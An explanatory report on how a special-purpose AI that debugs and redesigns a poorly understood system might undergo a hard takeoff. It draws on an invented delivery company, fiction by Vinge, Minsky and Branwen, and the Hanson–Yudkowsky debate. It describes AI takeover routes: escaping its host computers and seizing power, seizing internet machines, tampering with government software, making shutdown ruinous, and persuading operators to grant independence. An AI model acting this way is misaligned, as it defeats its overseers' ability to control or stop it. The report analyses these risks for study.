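# Hard takeoff from a special-purpose AI that manages, debugs and redesigns a system no one fully understands

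## The scenario and its terms

A hard takeoff is a rise in the ability of an artificial intelligence (AI) from roughly human level to far beyond it, too fast for people to respond while it happens. Most accounts begin with a general AI, which can already do most of what a person can do by thinking. A less common account begins with a special-purpose AI, built for one kind of task such as scheduling or trading. Its owners put it in charge of a system too complex for any one person to understand, and it helps them debug and then redesign that system. Because its own code is part of the system, it also helps debug and redesign itself, until no one around it can check its work or do that work in its place.

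In this report, a managing AI is an AI in that position. Its operators are the people responsible for running, checking and, if necessary, stopping it.

### An invented delivery network

This section uses the example of a company that delivers parcels across a whole country. The company and all figures about it are invented. Its software has grown for twenty-five years. Separate programs plan routes, sort parcels in the warehouses, and set prices, driver shifts and fuel orders, and each program depends on the others in undocumented ways. The engineers who wrote the oldest parts have retired. Most parcels still arrive, even though knowledge of the software is split among several hundred people and none of them understands all of it.

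The company buys a scheduling AI to decide which parcel goes in which van. Since the AI works with records from every depot, it finds oddities that no single team could see. For example, vans leave one northern depot half empty on the Tuesday after each public holiday, a problem two engineers have already spent a month on. The operators give the AI access to the source code, and it traces the problem to the pricing program, where a rounding rule pushes a few thousand orders past a cut-off time whenever the holiday calendar changes. The operators fix the rule and are understandably impressed.

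So they ask the AI to draft the repairs as well. An engineer spends an afternoon reading each of the first hundred or so, and nearly all of them work. The engineers switch to reading summaries, and after a year the company lets the AI propose designs, such as one new route planner to replace three old ones. The new planner cuts fuel use by 8 per cent but is harder to read than the three it replaced.

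The scheduling AI is itself one of the programs in the network, and so is the fault-tracing tool it relies on. When the AI looks for what is slowing down repairs, it finds that the tool is part of the problem and repairs it, with the operators' approval. A fault that used to take ten days to trace now takes nine, and the new version of the tool traces some faults in its own code that the previous version missed. Several years later, an engineer who wants to check a proposed change must first understand a design that an earlier version of the AI produced to fix a weakness only the AI had found. The operators can still switch the AI off, but they no longer know how to deliver the parcels without it.

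Each step in this scenario is reasonable, because people grant the AI each new permission after it has done well with the last. How closely a real system resembles the scenario depends on whether the AI's work increases its own ability to make improvements, whether people still understand what they run, and whether improvement speeds up, holds steady or stalls.

Parts of the early stages already exist. *CARE* (2026) describes a customer-service agent in which reviewing past work, tracing errors to their source and training a new model all run automatically. A new version goes into service only after it passes an evaluation and a release check. People keep control of what goes live, and the paper's term for this arrangement is "human-on-the-loop". The delivery company is at roughly this stage when its engineers begin reading summaries.

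### Why the loop closes

Here, a loop is closed when the skill that improves is also the skill that does the improving. A chess program doesn't meet this condition, because it can only play chess, and improving it takes programming. Its programmers don't become better at programming when it becomes better at chess. (A program that trains by playing against itself partly meets the condition, since stronger play makes for better practice games, but its training procedure stays as its programmers wrote it.) A debugger takes in code and produces better code, and it is itself code. If its operators run it on itself, a gain in its skill carries over into the next round.

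By that measure, the delivery company's AI starts out like the chess program, because producing better van schedules does not improve the program that makes them. The AI can improve itself only once the operators have given it the job of finding and repairing faults and have included its own code in what it may repair. If it may not change its own code, even a superb debugger depends on others to improve it.

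A closed loop makes recursive self-improvement possible. In this process, each improvement to an AI makes it better at producing the next one, with or without human help. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the definition to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer on AI risk, who distinguished growth in a system's capacity to improve from improvement at its tasks. The "self" in the name can mislead, since *From AGI to ASI* (2026) applies the term to any AI that contributes to its own research and development, whether through better code, better data or a division of labour among many AIs. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly says that the loop can run through AI agents, people, automated tests and computers together, with no single program rewriting itself.

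Engineers who approve every repair therefore limit the loop's speed but do not break it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models a research organisation, including its people, with a delay between a gain in the AI's capability and the resulting gain in research productivity. Only part of the potential gain may carry through to the research. If the delivery company releases new software once a month, its loop can run at most twelve times a year, however quickly the AI drafts repairs. Running it more often would require shortening the checking.

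*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) and *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, use "loop closure" for autonomy, meaning how little people intervene. This report uses the term differently. The delivery AI's loop is closed even though engineers still sign off each change. A chess program that retrained itself every night without human involvement would not have a closed loop, because it would not be using its chess to write better training software.

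A closed loop can also be very weak. *Superintelligence 6*, a post from an online reading group on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives the example of Google making web search 10 per cent faster. Google's own staff search the web too, so the company gets slightly better at improving search. But if searching takes up 0.5 per cent of their working hours, this saves only 0.05 per cent of their time, and the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast as the last. Finding faults is a much larger part of improving software than web search is. If it took up half the work of improving the delivery AI, the same 10 per cent gain would save 5 per cent a round. Google in this example is far from what Bostrom calls "crossover", the point at which a system's further improvement comes mainly from its own actions.

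A self-improvement loop can also stall. The mailing-list post *Mike Perry's work on self-improving AI* describes an experiment in which a "doctor" program looked for improvements it could make to a "patient". After two or three rounds, the improved doctor could find nothing further to change. The post attributes this partly to a small repertoire of tricks and a starting program that Perry had deliberately kept stupid, so the result is weak evidence about more capable programs.

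Many systems that carry the label today do not improve the procedure that improves them. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026), which surveys 45 self-improving systems, finds that this procedure is almost always a fixed program. The delivery AI would be in the same position if it could rewrite every program in the network except its own fault-tracer.

### From narrow skill to broad ability

Nothing in the scenario so far makes the delivery AI good at anything besides software. Even the best debugger might be unable to negotiate a lease or predict a rival firm's next move. Yet the scenario is supposed to end in a hard takeoff, with an AI far more capable than the people who run it.

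The step from repair to design has to bridge this gap. A repair has a clear test of success, such as whether the vans leave full. A new design for a delivery network has no such test. It requires judgement about what customers will want, how drivers will respond to a different shift pattern and what regulators will allow, and designing a better AI to run the network requires original AI research. An AI that keeps getting better at redesigning the network may have to become broadly capable, or it may improve only at the parts it can measure. The scenario depends on the first possibility, so it needs an argument for it.

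The founding argument about runaway improvement concerns a general AI rather than a special-purpose one. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design still better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good added that this machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The science fiction writer Vinge (1993) reprints the passage in *Technological Singularity*.

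Good infers that a machine better than people at all intellectual activities would be better at any one of them, which is a safe inference. The delivery AI starts with one activity and must acquire the rest for the scenario to work.

In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky argues that an AI must do more than edit its source code to take over its own improvement completely. It must understand AI theory the way human researchers do, well enough to rewrite the standard textbook. He expects that ability to arrive at about the stage where an AI can handle most of what humans handle, though he admits he is relying on an intuition he does not fully trust. If he is right, a special-purpose AI could not fully take over its own improvement until it had stopped being special-purpose. He allows that the process might start in a more primitive system and build up to that point, and the delivery scenario would depend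 on that possibility.

Existing systems provide little evidence that narrow improvement broadens into general ability. Of the 45 systems in *MetaRSI / RSI2*, 69 per cent improve against a target that a machine can check, such as a test suite or an exact answer. Gains of that kind on scientific benchmarks show ability tied to the benchmark, not general ability in the science. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* likewise warns that a change to one component need not improve a system's general research ability. Narrow improvement could still broaden, but success at debugging is not enough reason to assume that it will.

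Another version of the scenario does not require a broadly capable AI. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 6*, one reader suggested that a takeoff might need only an AI that is extremely good in one area critical to civilisation, such as finance or warfare, and that can defeat attempts to stop it. The reader's example is a trading AI that arranges its investments so that shutting it down would ruin many powerful institutions. The delivery AI could become similarly hard to shut down without planning to, if hospitals came to depend on it for medicines. This version assumes less, but it also leads to a weaker conclusion, that people may be unable to switch off a system without serious harm even though it is still far less capable than they are outside its own field.

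### Fast, accelerating or sudden

According to *Superintelligence 6*, Bostrom sorts takeoffs by the time between human-level machine intelligence and superintelligence. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. *AI Takeoff*, a reference page on the discussion site LessWrong, counts anything from minutes to months as hard, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord group months, weeks and days together as fast. A six-month takeoff is therefore moderate for Bostrom, hard by the LessWrong definition, and fast for Cotton-Barratt and Ord. For operators, the useful test is whether they can respond in time. A company that needs two years to replace its software could lose control during a takeoff that Bostrom would call moderate.

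These definitions measure takeoff from the moment an AI reaches human level. A special-purpose AI has no such moment, because it beats people at scheduling from its first day and cannot do most other things at all. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) acknowledges the underlying assumption that intelligence exists and can be compared between systems. For a managing AI, a more workable starting point is the day it finds and repairs faults about as well as its operators do.

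An intelligence explosion need not be a hard takeoff. In Chalmers's version of Good's argument, AI more intelligent than any human leads "soon after" to AI that exceeds the most intelligent person by as much as that person exceeds a mouse. He defines "soon after" as within decades, though he allows that years would not be an unreasonable guess. Someone could therefore accept every premise and still expect people to have plenty of time to react.

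Arguments about takeoff often conflate the claims that growth is fast, that it accelerates and that it jumps. Suppose the delivery company scores its AI by the number of faults it repairs in a week. If the score doubles every month, growth is fast. If the first doubling takes a year, the next six months and the one after that three, growth is accelerating, because the doubling time shrinks. If the score rises by 2 per cent a month for three years and then a single release multiplies it by ten, that is a discontinuity, meaning a jump well above the earlier trend. Any of these can happen without the others. Steady monthly doubling is fast but involves neither acceleration, in this sense, nor a jump. If the doubling time shrinks from forty years to thirty, growth is accelerating but still slow. A jump can also happen once, with no fast or accelerating growth after it.

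A closed loop is most directly relevant to acceleration, but does not guarantee it. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky compares the loop to a bond whose owner reinvests the interest in more bonds, which turns a fixed income into compound growth. But at a fixed interest rate, the investment doubles at even intervals. The intervals shrink only if the rate rises, and that depends on how quickly further improvements get harder to find. In their 2008 debate, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson disagreed largely about whether the loop would also produce a jump.

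Operators who measure rarely can easily mistake smooth growth for a jump. Suppose the delivery AI's score doubles every month and the company's board reviews it twice a year. The board sees only 100 repairs a week in January and 6,400 in July, while a weekly log would show an even curve with six doublings. Vinge thought that the event setting off a runaway would probably surprise even the researchers involved, who would protest that they had only been "tweaking some parameters". Some of that surprise would be avoidable. Operators who measure often can see a smooth rise coming, even a steep one, but they could not foresee a true discontinuity from earlier measurements.

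## Written versions of the scenario since 1981

Versions of this scenario have circulated since 1981, ranging from full stories to a few sentences in a debate. Stories show what the scenario assumes but not how likely it is, because an author can choose any ending. Anyone who writes the scenario out has to explain, or visibly skip, how an AI with one job becomes good at others and why nobody stops it in time, and writers' answers differ a great deal.

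### A guard program that grew unnoticed

*True Names* (Vinge, 1981) describes an America whose government has relied on automated planning for thirty years. Programs have gradually replaced the written rules that officials once followed, and they now allocate resources, suggest legislation and outline military strategy directly from the government's databases.

An intruder known as the Mailman has been altering these programs. Investigators discover this largely by luck, because a few offices of the Federal Screw Standards Commission still keep their main records on paper, and those records don't match decisions issued in the commission's name. Investigators can directly check only the older departments' programs, and about 30 per cent of those show tampering. One official estimates that a large team of technicians and lawyers would need months to make just the changes found so far. The tampering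 has gone on for at least a year, and nobody can tell who benefits from it.

The hackers who deal with the Mailman long took him for a clown with cheap equipment. He communicates only by teleprinter, and a reply can take an hour or a week. One hacker, Erythrina, works out that the delay is real because ordinary programs carry out the Mailman's quick actions, while the mind behind them needs at least an hour to respond. She suspects an alien in the asteroid belt, but the Mailman turns out to descend from a government security program. The AI pioneer Minsky (1984), in the "Society of Mind" version of his epilogue to *True Names*, also attributed the teleprinter to slowness, writing that the Mailman "cannot spare the time" to disguise itself as a person.

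This growth is gradual. The hackers have known of the Mailman for about two years, and each change to the government's programs is small. On Bostrom's scale that would be a moderate takeoff at the fastest. The extra time doesn't help the government, because it can't respond to changes it doesn't notice, and it has no trustworthy copy of most of its programs to compare with what is running.

Vinge doesn't show how the guard program became a broadly capable mind. By the time the reader meets the Mailman, it is recruiting hackers with promises of wealth and has apparently arranged a coup in Venezuela. The novella also gives a reason to doubt that such a step would be easy. The Mailman's main defence is a program modelled on a murdered hacker, which has more computing power than either of the two people fighting it but still loses to them because it lacks imagination. If computing power alone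 doesn't make that program inventive, something else must have made the Mailman inventive.

The fast growth in the book happens to two people, the hackers Erythrina and Roger Pollack. To hunt the Mailman, they obtain almost unlimited access to the government's computers, which they control through electrodes on the scalp. They take processing power from several hundred unknowing users and finish in three minutes a search that should have taken hours. The added power helps them take more, and within seconds they are the biggest computer users in North America. They take over foreign data centres within minutes, then break into the military network, which no ordinary group of people could have done. When the fighting ends, they control every connected computer on or near the Earth.

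Each machine Pollack and Erythrina collect helps them collect more, but they collect only machines that already exist, so their growth must stop when they have them all. Writers on takeoff use the term "hardware overhang" for computing power that is already in place when a program able to use it arrives. An overhang can make a rise in power very fast even if nobody has designed a better mind.

### Leaving the programming to programs

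In Vinge's novella the government loses control to an intruder, but Minsky expected people to hand over much of their control voluntarily, because it would save them work. He began with icons, such as a sign on a door or a picture on a computer screen, which show people what they can do with a thing but not how it works. People get along well without knowing, and he thought the same would happen with software. Instead of writing out procedures, people would express what they wanted in words, gestures or examples, and immense programs able to understand intentions would write the code.

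He didn't expect users to miss the details, since he thought they cared about what a program does and never about how it works. He also noted that attempts to draw icons for the inner workings of programs had gone worse than attempts to draw them for the programs' uses. A summary of a repair at the delivery company works much like an icon, in that it is easier to summarize well what the repair achieves than how it does so.

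Minsky's first risk is letting a servant, human or machine, choose how to reach a goal. The more methods the servant may use, the more likely it is that it has misunderstood the goal and that its owner will find out too late. The second risk is self-deception. People's wishes are often mixed, but they like to think they know exactly what they want and only have trouble putting it into words. If the delivery company asks for "a better network" without having decided between cheap and fast delivery, the AI will in effect decide for it.

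Minsky said the "ultimate risk" comes when people design goal-achieving programs that use learning and "self-evolution" to make themselves more and more powerful. He thought people would be tempted to do this partly for the power and partly to avoid working out what they want. He suggested that someone with three wishes might use the first to ask the genie what to wish for. The owner of such a machine would no longer choose the goal or the means, and Minsky thought even the slightest carelessness in its design could lead it to put its own goals first.

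This version explains the AI's breadth better than *True Names* does, because the job was never really narrow. To interpret what a customer means by "soon" or "not too expensive", a program needs a good deal of information about people. The claim about the slightest accident is much less well supported. Minsky illustrated it with examples from four works of fiction, including Arthur C. Clarke's computer HAL and the Mailman, and he gave no estimate of how quickly any of this would happen.

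### Dangerous without being general

In an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter on takeoff speed, a reader proposed a trading AI that would not need broad abilities, because its investments would make it ruinous to shut down. The reader added that letting the AI run would make money for powerful institutions, at least up to a point, and that the effect would grow as the AI took over more of the world economy. A second example is a military AI that protects itself with a huge bomb on a tripwire.

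Neither AI has to redesign itself or discover that it should protect itself. The reader allowed that an AI's makers could include this protection among its goals. A fund might well ask for a portfolio that nobody can afford to liquidate. Pollack relies on much the same protection at the end of Vinge's novella, when he refuses an order from officials who could have him killed. He and Erythrina are the officials' only experts on threats like the Mailman.

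In a separate online exchange, critics doubted that a trading AI could change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. One argued that the biggest profits come from founding a company around an important new product, which an AI restricted to buying and selling cannot do. It would have to understand the world extremely well to get around that restriction, for instance by sending messages through share prices. High-speed trading also leaves too little time for large models to run. These are good reasons to doubt that trading would make an AI superintelligent, but they are weaker against the original example, which depends on how much of the economy the AI holds rather than on how clever it is.

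Nobody in the discussion of Bostrom's chapter described an AI that manages and debugs a large system. The closest suggestion was that the first good program for optimising algorithms could work on its own source code, an entirely abstract task that would require no knowledge of the outside world. Another reader pointed out that early on it may be hard to tell whether an AI is improving itself or its developers are improving it. Similarly, a child gets faster at counting pennies partly through practice and partly because someone shows the child how to count them in groups of five.

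The same reader argued that developers could increase an AI's effective computing power a millionfold, perhaps within two years, without the AI improving itself. New software is often inefficient, and the reader's experience with databases and matrix calculations suggested that tuning could make it a thousand times faster. A rich enough backer could supply a thousand times more hardware. The host of the discussion asked why developers would leave such gains unused until the AI had reached human level. If they had already tuned the software and bought the hardware by then, little of the increase would remain.

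One objection in the discussion concerns scheduling, the delivery AI's original job. For many scheduling problems, computer scientists believe that the time needed to find the best answer grows exponentially with the size of the problem. If every additional parcel doubles the time, an AI that becomes a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more parcels, because 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024. A millionfold speed-up adds about twenty. The reader who raised this conceded that programs for such problems have had great practical success, and a company can do very well with a schedule that is merely good. The argument therefore doesn't rule out rapid gains in general, but it does suggest that an AI could become vastly faster and still do its original job only slightly better.

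### A jump during a single night

*It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), by the essayist Gwern Branwen, is a much more technical story in which computing power and luck both matter. A researcher at a fictional technology company repeats an experiment because a reviewer asked for error bars. The experiment, called HQU, searches for better learning programs. Branwen presents it as a descendant of AutoML-Zero, a real program that evolves learning algorithms from basic mathematical operations.

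HQU begins with random code. It runs each candidate program in a large family of simulated games and breeds new candidates from those that score well. Over many rounds, this process rediscovers the standard methods of machine learning, including layered neural networks and gradient descent, which adjusts a network in small steps to reduce its errors. It eventually produces a rule that lets a network learn during a task and carry what it has learned into the next one. Branwen assumes that future networks can do this without catastrophic forgetting, the loss of older skills when a network learns new ones.

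HQU has a narrow purpose but extremely broad training. The training moves from games to predicting text and images, using websites, competing in teams and writing programs. A single network learns all of these tasks because skill at one helps with others. Branwen uses this training to explain how an AI built for one job gains general ability. HQU's job is to find better ways to learn, so its work can feed back into its own learning from the start, unlike the delivery AI's.

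The researcher expects the run to finish by the next afternoon. It processes data in very large batches, so thousands of chips can work at once. It also stays below 50,000 petaflop-days of computing, the threshold at which an international agreement in the story requires a report. (One petaflop-day is a thousand trillion calculations a second for a day.) A larger run would need a month's notice and approval from an ethics board, and the researcher has a deadline.

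At some point HQU makes a slightly better choice than usual, and the benefits compound. Branwen doesn't settle on a cause, which might be a single line of code, the repair of an invisible fault in how the network stores memories, or a design that people tried thirty years earlier and abandoned too soon. Then, at three in the morning, the network abruptly changes how it solves a whole class of problems and acquires a concept of itself as an agent in the world. Researchers had expected this only from models at least a hundred times larger.

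Nobody is watching, but the researcher would probably have missed the change anyway, because the charts show average performance across all tasks. In a hypothetical case where one task in a hundred belongs to the affected class and success on those tasks jumps from 40 to 100 per cent, the overall average rises by only 0.6 points. Frequent measurement can show that an apparent jump was smooth growth. Here the measurements are frequent enough but too coarse to distinguish a real jump from ordinary variation.

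HQU has also read stories about AIs that seize power, and it begins to consider that it may be such an AI. It then leans towards acting as they would, and takes its own behaviour as evidence that the idea is right. After leaving the company's computers, it could hide for years, which would improve its chances if no one had noticed. It can't be sure of that, so it chooses to move quickly, which explains part of the speed in this version.

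The plot depends on a remarkable run of luck. Branwen openly acknowledges that most HQU runs fail and that a model of this size should almost never make the breakthrough. But a small chance per run is not reassuring if enough people run such experiments. If the chance were one in ten thousand and there were a thousand runs a year, the average wait would be ten years. These figures are also invented, and the story gives no basis for estimating the real ones.

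### Which skills are enough

HQU trains on nearly everything, so its story doesn't show how little an AI could start with and still improve itself. A short sketch on an online forum explores that question with an AI built to win people over to a political view. The company gives the AI full permission to redesign itself.

At first the AI improves by testing messages on people, using theories of influence too complicated for a person to hold in mind. It learns statistics to run better tests. Eventually its design keeps it from representing more complicated theories, and it needs AI research that it doesn't know how to do. So it persuades its operators to give it more independence and hires experts to study its code. Their work leads to discoveries about reasoning that make it superhuman at everything.

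The author suggests that certain sets of skills may be "RSI-complete", meaning sufficient for recursive self-improvement. General reasoning might be enough for an AI that knows no computer science but can teach itself the subject. An AI highly skilled in computer science might need much less general reasoning. Nobody has a theory good enough to determine which sets of skills are sufficient, and the author compares developing AI under those conditions to driving blindfolded towards a cliff.

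If this is right, it matters whether an AI can use a narrow skill to gain others. A persuasive AI can recruit helpers, and a trading AI could pay for them. The delivery AI can't use its skill at finding faults this way unless its operators let it hire people or spend money. Hired researchers would also work at human speed, so an AI that depended on them could not take off in days. The scenario most needs to explain how the AI gets from a narrow skill to general ability. The sketch covers this step in one sentence, in which the AI unlocks the secrets of reasoning, without describing what those secrets are or how long the work takes.

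Each version rests on one assumption more heavily than on the rest.

| Version | What the AI was built for | Pace of the change | Assumption it needs most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge's Mailman | Guarding government computers | Years | Nobody compares the running programs with the ones officials approved |
| Minsky's program-writers | Turning people's intentions into software | Not stated | People choose to build programs that increase their own power |
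| The trading AI | Buying and selling investments | As fast as its holdings grow | Stopping it would cost powerful institutions more than they will accept |
| Branwen's HQU | Finding better ways to learn | About a day | A small, lucky change compounds into general ability before anyone notices |
| The persuasion AI | Changing political opinions | Not stated | Influence over people can supply every skill the AI lacks |

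## The 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson over a sudden takeoff

Yudkowsky and Hanson debated in a long series of blog posts in late 2008. The book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects those posts and some they wrote after the debate. "Foom" is their word for an AI improving itself extremely fast.

Yudkowsky expected AI ability to rise within weeks or hours, and he expected the rise to be local, meaning that one AI would leave every other system behind. He thought most critics objected to the speed, while Hanson objected to the locality. Hanson doubted both. He found it hardest to believe that an AI's ability might double in an hour, which was far faster than past growth rates or what most AI researchers he had talked to expected. The speed mattered because such a fast rise would be over before rival teams could react. But a fast rise need not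 be local. A delivery company's AI could improve very quickly without giving the company a lead if its competitors' AIs improved just as quickly.

### A loop that stalls or runs away

In his central argument, Yudkowsky noted that natural selection produced human brains, which produced science and technology, but that nobody has yet used technology to redesign the brain. The inventors of farming had the same brain structures as people today. Yudkowsky argued that progress has still been roughly exponential, or a little faster, even though the brains behind it have barely changed. He saw no reason why a system that also improves its own intelligence should follow the same curve.

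Yudkowsky's example of a closed loop was an AI that devises a better way to store memories and then uses it to store its own. He expected any such loop either to stall or to run away. An optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, stalls because running it on its own code speeds it up once, by perhaps 50 per cent, and running it again changes nothing. A loop runs away if the improvement multiplier, k, is above one, meaning that each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of the same size. The gains then keep growing. If k is 0.5, a first improvement leads to a second gain half its size, then a third a quarter its size, and the total never exceeds twice the first gain.

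The letter k comes from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, recounts the first human-made chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each time the team pulled a neutron-absorbing rod further out of a pile of uranium and graphite, the neutron count rose and then levelled off, until the last pull, after which it kept rising. k was now 1.0006, and the count doubled every two minutes until the team stopped the reaction 28 minutes later. It grew that slowly only because it needed the roughly 0.6 per cent of neutrons that emerge late. With the same k among the immediate neutrons alone, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

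A small increase in k from just below 1 to just above it therefore turns a process that dies out into one that grows. But growth just above 1 may be slow, and its speed depends on how long each round takes. Suppose each release of the delivery AI is 2 per cent better than the last at producing the next one. Its ability then doubles after 35 releases. That takes almost three years if engineers approve one release a month, or about a day and a half if the AI releases a new version every hour without approval.

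One reader of Yudkowsky's posts made a similar objection using the equation for compound growth, in which the rate of improvement is current ability multiplied by a constant. The constant can take any value, so the equation has no special middle case and no line between fast and slow. Predicting the speed requires estimating the constant.

Another reader asked how Yudkowsky could call a six-month takeoff unlikely when he had said that no mathematics would predict the course of a hard takeoff. Yudkowsky answered that predicting an asteroid's exact path is a different problem from estimating the size of the gap it must pass through to hit the Earth. He saw growth at a pace that suits human beings as a similarly narrow target, a "keyhole", and thought an AI would almost certainly miss it and look either stuck or explosive to humans.

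The objection about the constant is mathematically correct, since the equation gives smooth growth at every positive rate. Yudkowsky's reply is about probability and depends on the range of human-scale doubling times being narrow. Doubling times between one second and a million years span about thirteen and a half factors of ten, and those between a month and thirty years span about two and a half. If every factor of ten were equally likely, an AI's doubling time would fall in the human range about one time in five. This calculation is crude, and other limits would change the answer, but it shows that landing in a narrow range is not necessarily unlikely.

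The rate of improvement is also not random. The reader who had asked about six months replied that people would do all the early work on an AI, possibly for many years, and that it would still rely on the human economy for parts after that. The delivery AI stays within the narrow range of rates that produces a soft takeoff for as long as its engineers insist on monthly releases.

Hanson objected to how Yudkowsky counted possibilities. He imagined a business that studies many models of demand for its product, nearly all of which predict either very slow or very fast growth. In the fast cases, a million-dollar investment returns billions, so the venture looks attractive even if the chance of a fast case is only 0.1 per cent. Hanson replied that very few million-dollar investments have ever returned billions. Nations and species also have complicated dynamics, and few grow a thousandfold. This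 is a good reason not to estimate the odds from a collection of possible growth curves. It is less effective against Yudkowsky's claim that the self-improvement loop is new, because no business, nation or species on record could redesign the minds doing the improving.

### Other sources of a jump

Yudkowsky also gave reasons to expect a discontinuity that don't depend entirely on the loop. One is that the design of minds may have a threshold, so that a mind improves gradually until one last part is in place and then becomes far more powerful. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95 per cent of their DNA and have brains with similar anatomy, yet only humans build complicated machines. Yudkowsky said this evidence only lightly suggests a threshold. Evolution had time for many adaptations after the two lines separated, so the difference might be their combined effect.

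He used the same comparison to argue that better brains had not become steadily harder to evolve. The human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and evolving it does not seem to have taken vastly more selection. Hanson replied that a factor of four was far from enough to show that natural selection does not have diminishing returns.

A managing AI might cross a smaller threshold. After repairing thousands of separate faults, it might work out how the old programs came to depend on one another and start finding many related faults at once. Operators can't learn from the comparison with chimpanzees whether their system contains a threshold like that.

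A sudden gain in computing power could also cause a jump. Yudkowsky described an AI that runs on a thousand processors and improves itself so slowly that the changes it has already planned will take another fifty years. It examines the code of operating systems and routers, then takes over the poorly defended computers on the internet. He supposed that ten thousand times as much computing power might make such an AI only ten times faster at improving itself, which would cut the fifty-year plan to five years. Every later improvement then applies to ten thousand times as much hardware, so it leads to more further improvements than it would have before. This could raise k from below one to above one, as adding uranium does in a nuclear pile.

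Yudkowsky pointed out that taking over those computers might require only fairly simple reasoning about a very large amount of code, which a managing AI already does. The delivery AI's operators might lend it the company's idle servers in the hope of faster repairs, so it might not have to break into anything. But extra computers help only if a lack of computing power is slowing improvement. If each four-week round includes three weeks of waiting for engineers and test deliveries, extra hardware can shorten the round by at most a week.

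Computers may also have speed that nobody yet knows how to use. A processor in 2008 ran at about two billion cycles a second, while a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times a second. Yudkowsky suspected that the brain compensates for its slowness by looking up a huge number of stored answers at once, and that a well-designed program on a mid-sized cluster could think much faster than a person. If so, whoever found the right program would get the speed immediately. One reader called this account patently false and argued that the brain's parallel processing does real computation, in which case a fast processor alone would not let a computer think faster than a person.

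Yudkowsky expected a further jump once an AI could do AI theory. One reader pointed out that this could make a takeoff less sudden. If the takeoff can't start until an AI can do that theoretical work, people might get years or decades of warning.

Yudkowsky allowed for more than one route to that point. In what he called the major nightmare scenario, programmers who only partly understand intelligence build a mind that is less clever than they are and does lower-quality work, but does it much faster. Its k passes one, and it reaches the level of a very smart human before it understands how intelligence works. A debugger that makes thousands of crude repairs to itself every night could follow this route.

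On another route, the AI becomes very good at several tasks but can't handle changing itself. Researchers improve it fairly smoothly, perhaps all the way to average human ability. Yudkowsky thought this less likely and said it would count somewhat against his position if it happened. The delivery AI would be on this route if it repaired every program in the network while human engineers still wrote its updates. He was more confident that an AI that had improved itself from stupidity to the level of a very smart human would not stop there, and that researchers could not get an AI well past human level without it coming to understand its own workings.

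### Many small improvements

A few weeks before most of these posts, Hanson had asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool. It owns tools that are useful for improving one another, and it plans to keep the improvements secret until it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. He wrote that tools do improve one another in bursts, but the bursts usually end quickly. By his count, only three in human history have been large and lasting enough to substantially change the world economy's growth rate.

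The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart's. In 1962 Engelbart proposed that a team could use computers to build better tools, then use those tools to build still better ones. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Few groups have had such a head start with such a general technology. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He doubted that even traveling forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much.

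Yudkowsky thought the difference lay mainly in how quickly a competitor's output feeds into its next round of work. A mouse may help a programmer write software, but it doesn't change the programmer's brain. By this standard, the delivery AI's work feeds back faster than Engelbart's did, because it can use an improved fault-tracer in its next repair. It may still need the thousands of small insights, and it would have to find most of them within a single company.

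Hanson's closest argument to the case of a managing AI came in 2010, after the main debate, and was about cities. The land in and around New York was worth about 5.5 trillion dollars in 2002, mostly because of how people have organised the place. No one deeply understands why it works so well, and different people understand different parts. Hanson made fun of the idea that some genius might discover a theory of cities, build a perfect one and use the profits to conquer the world. A city works because people have got many details right, and he thought the same was true of minds. Nobody knows enough to redesign a system all at once when its parts depend so closely on each other.

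The delivery network is a system of this kind. But Hanson's argument depends on what the designers don't know, and a managing AI's job is to find that out. The AI can also test a new design a thousand times on a copy of the software before any parcel moves, which no city planner can do with New York. The copy leaves out the drivers, the customers and the weather, so his case for gradual change is stronger for the parts of the network made up of people and roads than for the parts that are only code.

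The two men also disagreed about whether an AI gains more from a better design or from more knowledge. Hanson sympathised with Cyc, Douglas Lenat's project to hand-code common-sense knowledge for computers. Lenat had concluded from his earlier program, EURISKO, that AIs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. If Lenat was right, a brilliant new design would not be enough to cause a sudden takeoff.

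Yudkowsky replied that almost nothing in Cyc was real knowledge. He suggested replacing every English word in it with a random label and seeing what it could still do. He expected that a chess computer would play as well as before, while Cyc would keep only a little mathematics. Hanson answered that random labels would also ruin a person's ability to hold a conversation. The delivery AI's records would pass Yudkowsky's test fairly well, since the AI would still notice which vans leave half empty if every depot were renamed. A cleverer AI without those records would have to build them up first.

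### Who gets to keep an improvement

Hanson listed factors that decide how far the best competitor pulls ahead. The gap tends to widen if a few crucial choices determine quality, or if winning once makes it easier to win again. It tends to shrink if firms can learn what their rivals are doing, follow common standards or need each other's products. He argued that farming and industry spread their benefits more evenly than some earlier transitions had, mainly because information leaked more easily. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added some factors, but thought AI would favour a single winner.

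Yudkowsky's main reason was that AIs would find it hard to trade what they had learned. Suppose two AIs with identical code both see an apple for the first time. Each forms its own concept of an apple and builds further ideas on it, so in effect they think in different languages. If their designs differ, trading becomes much harder, and an AI can more easily use an improvement to its own code than sell it. He pointed out that people who wrote new AI programs in 2008 sometimes reused data but did not buy ready-made learned content.

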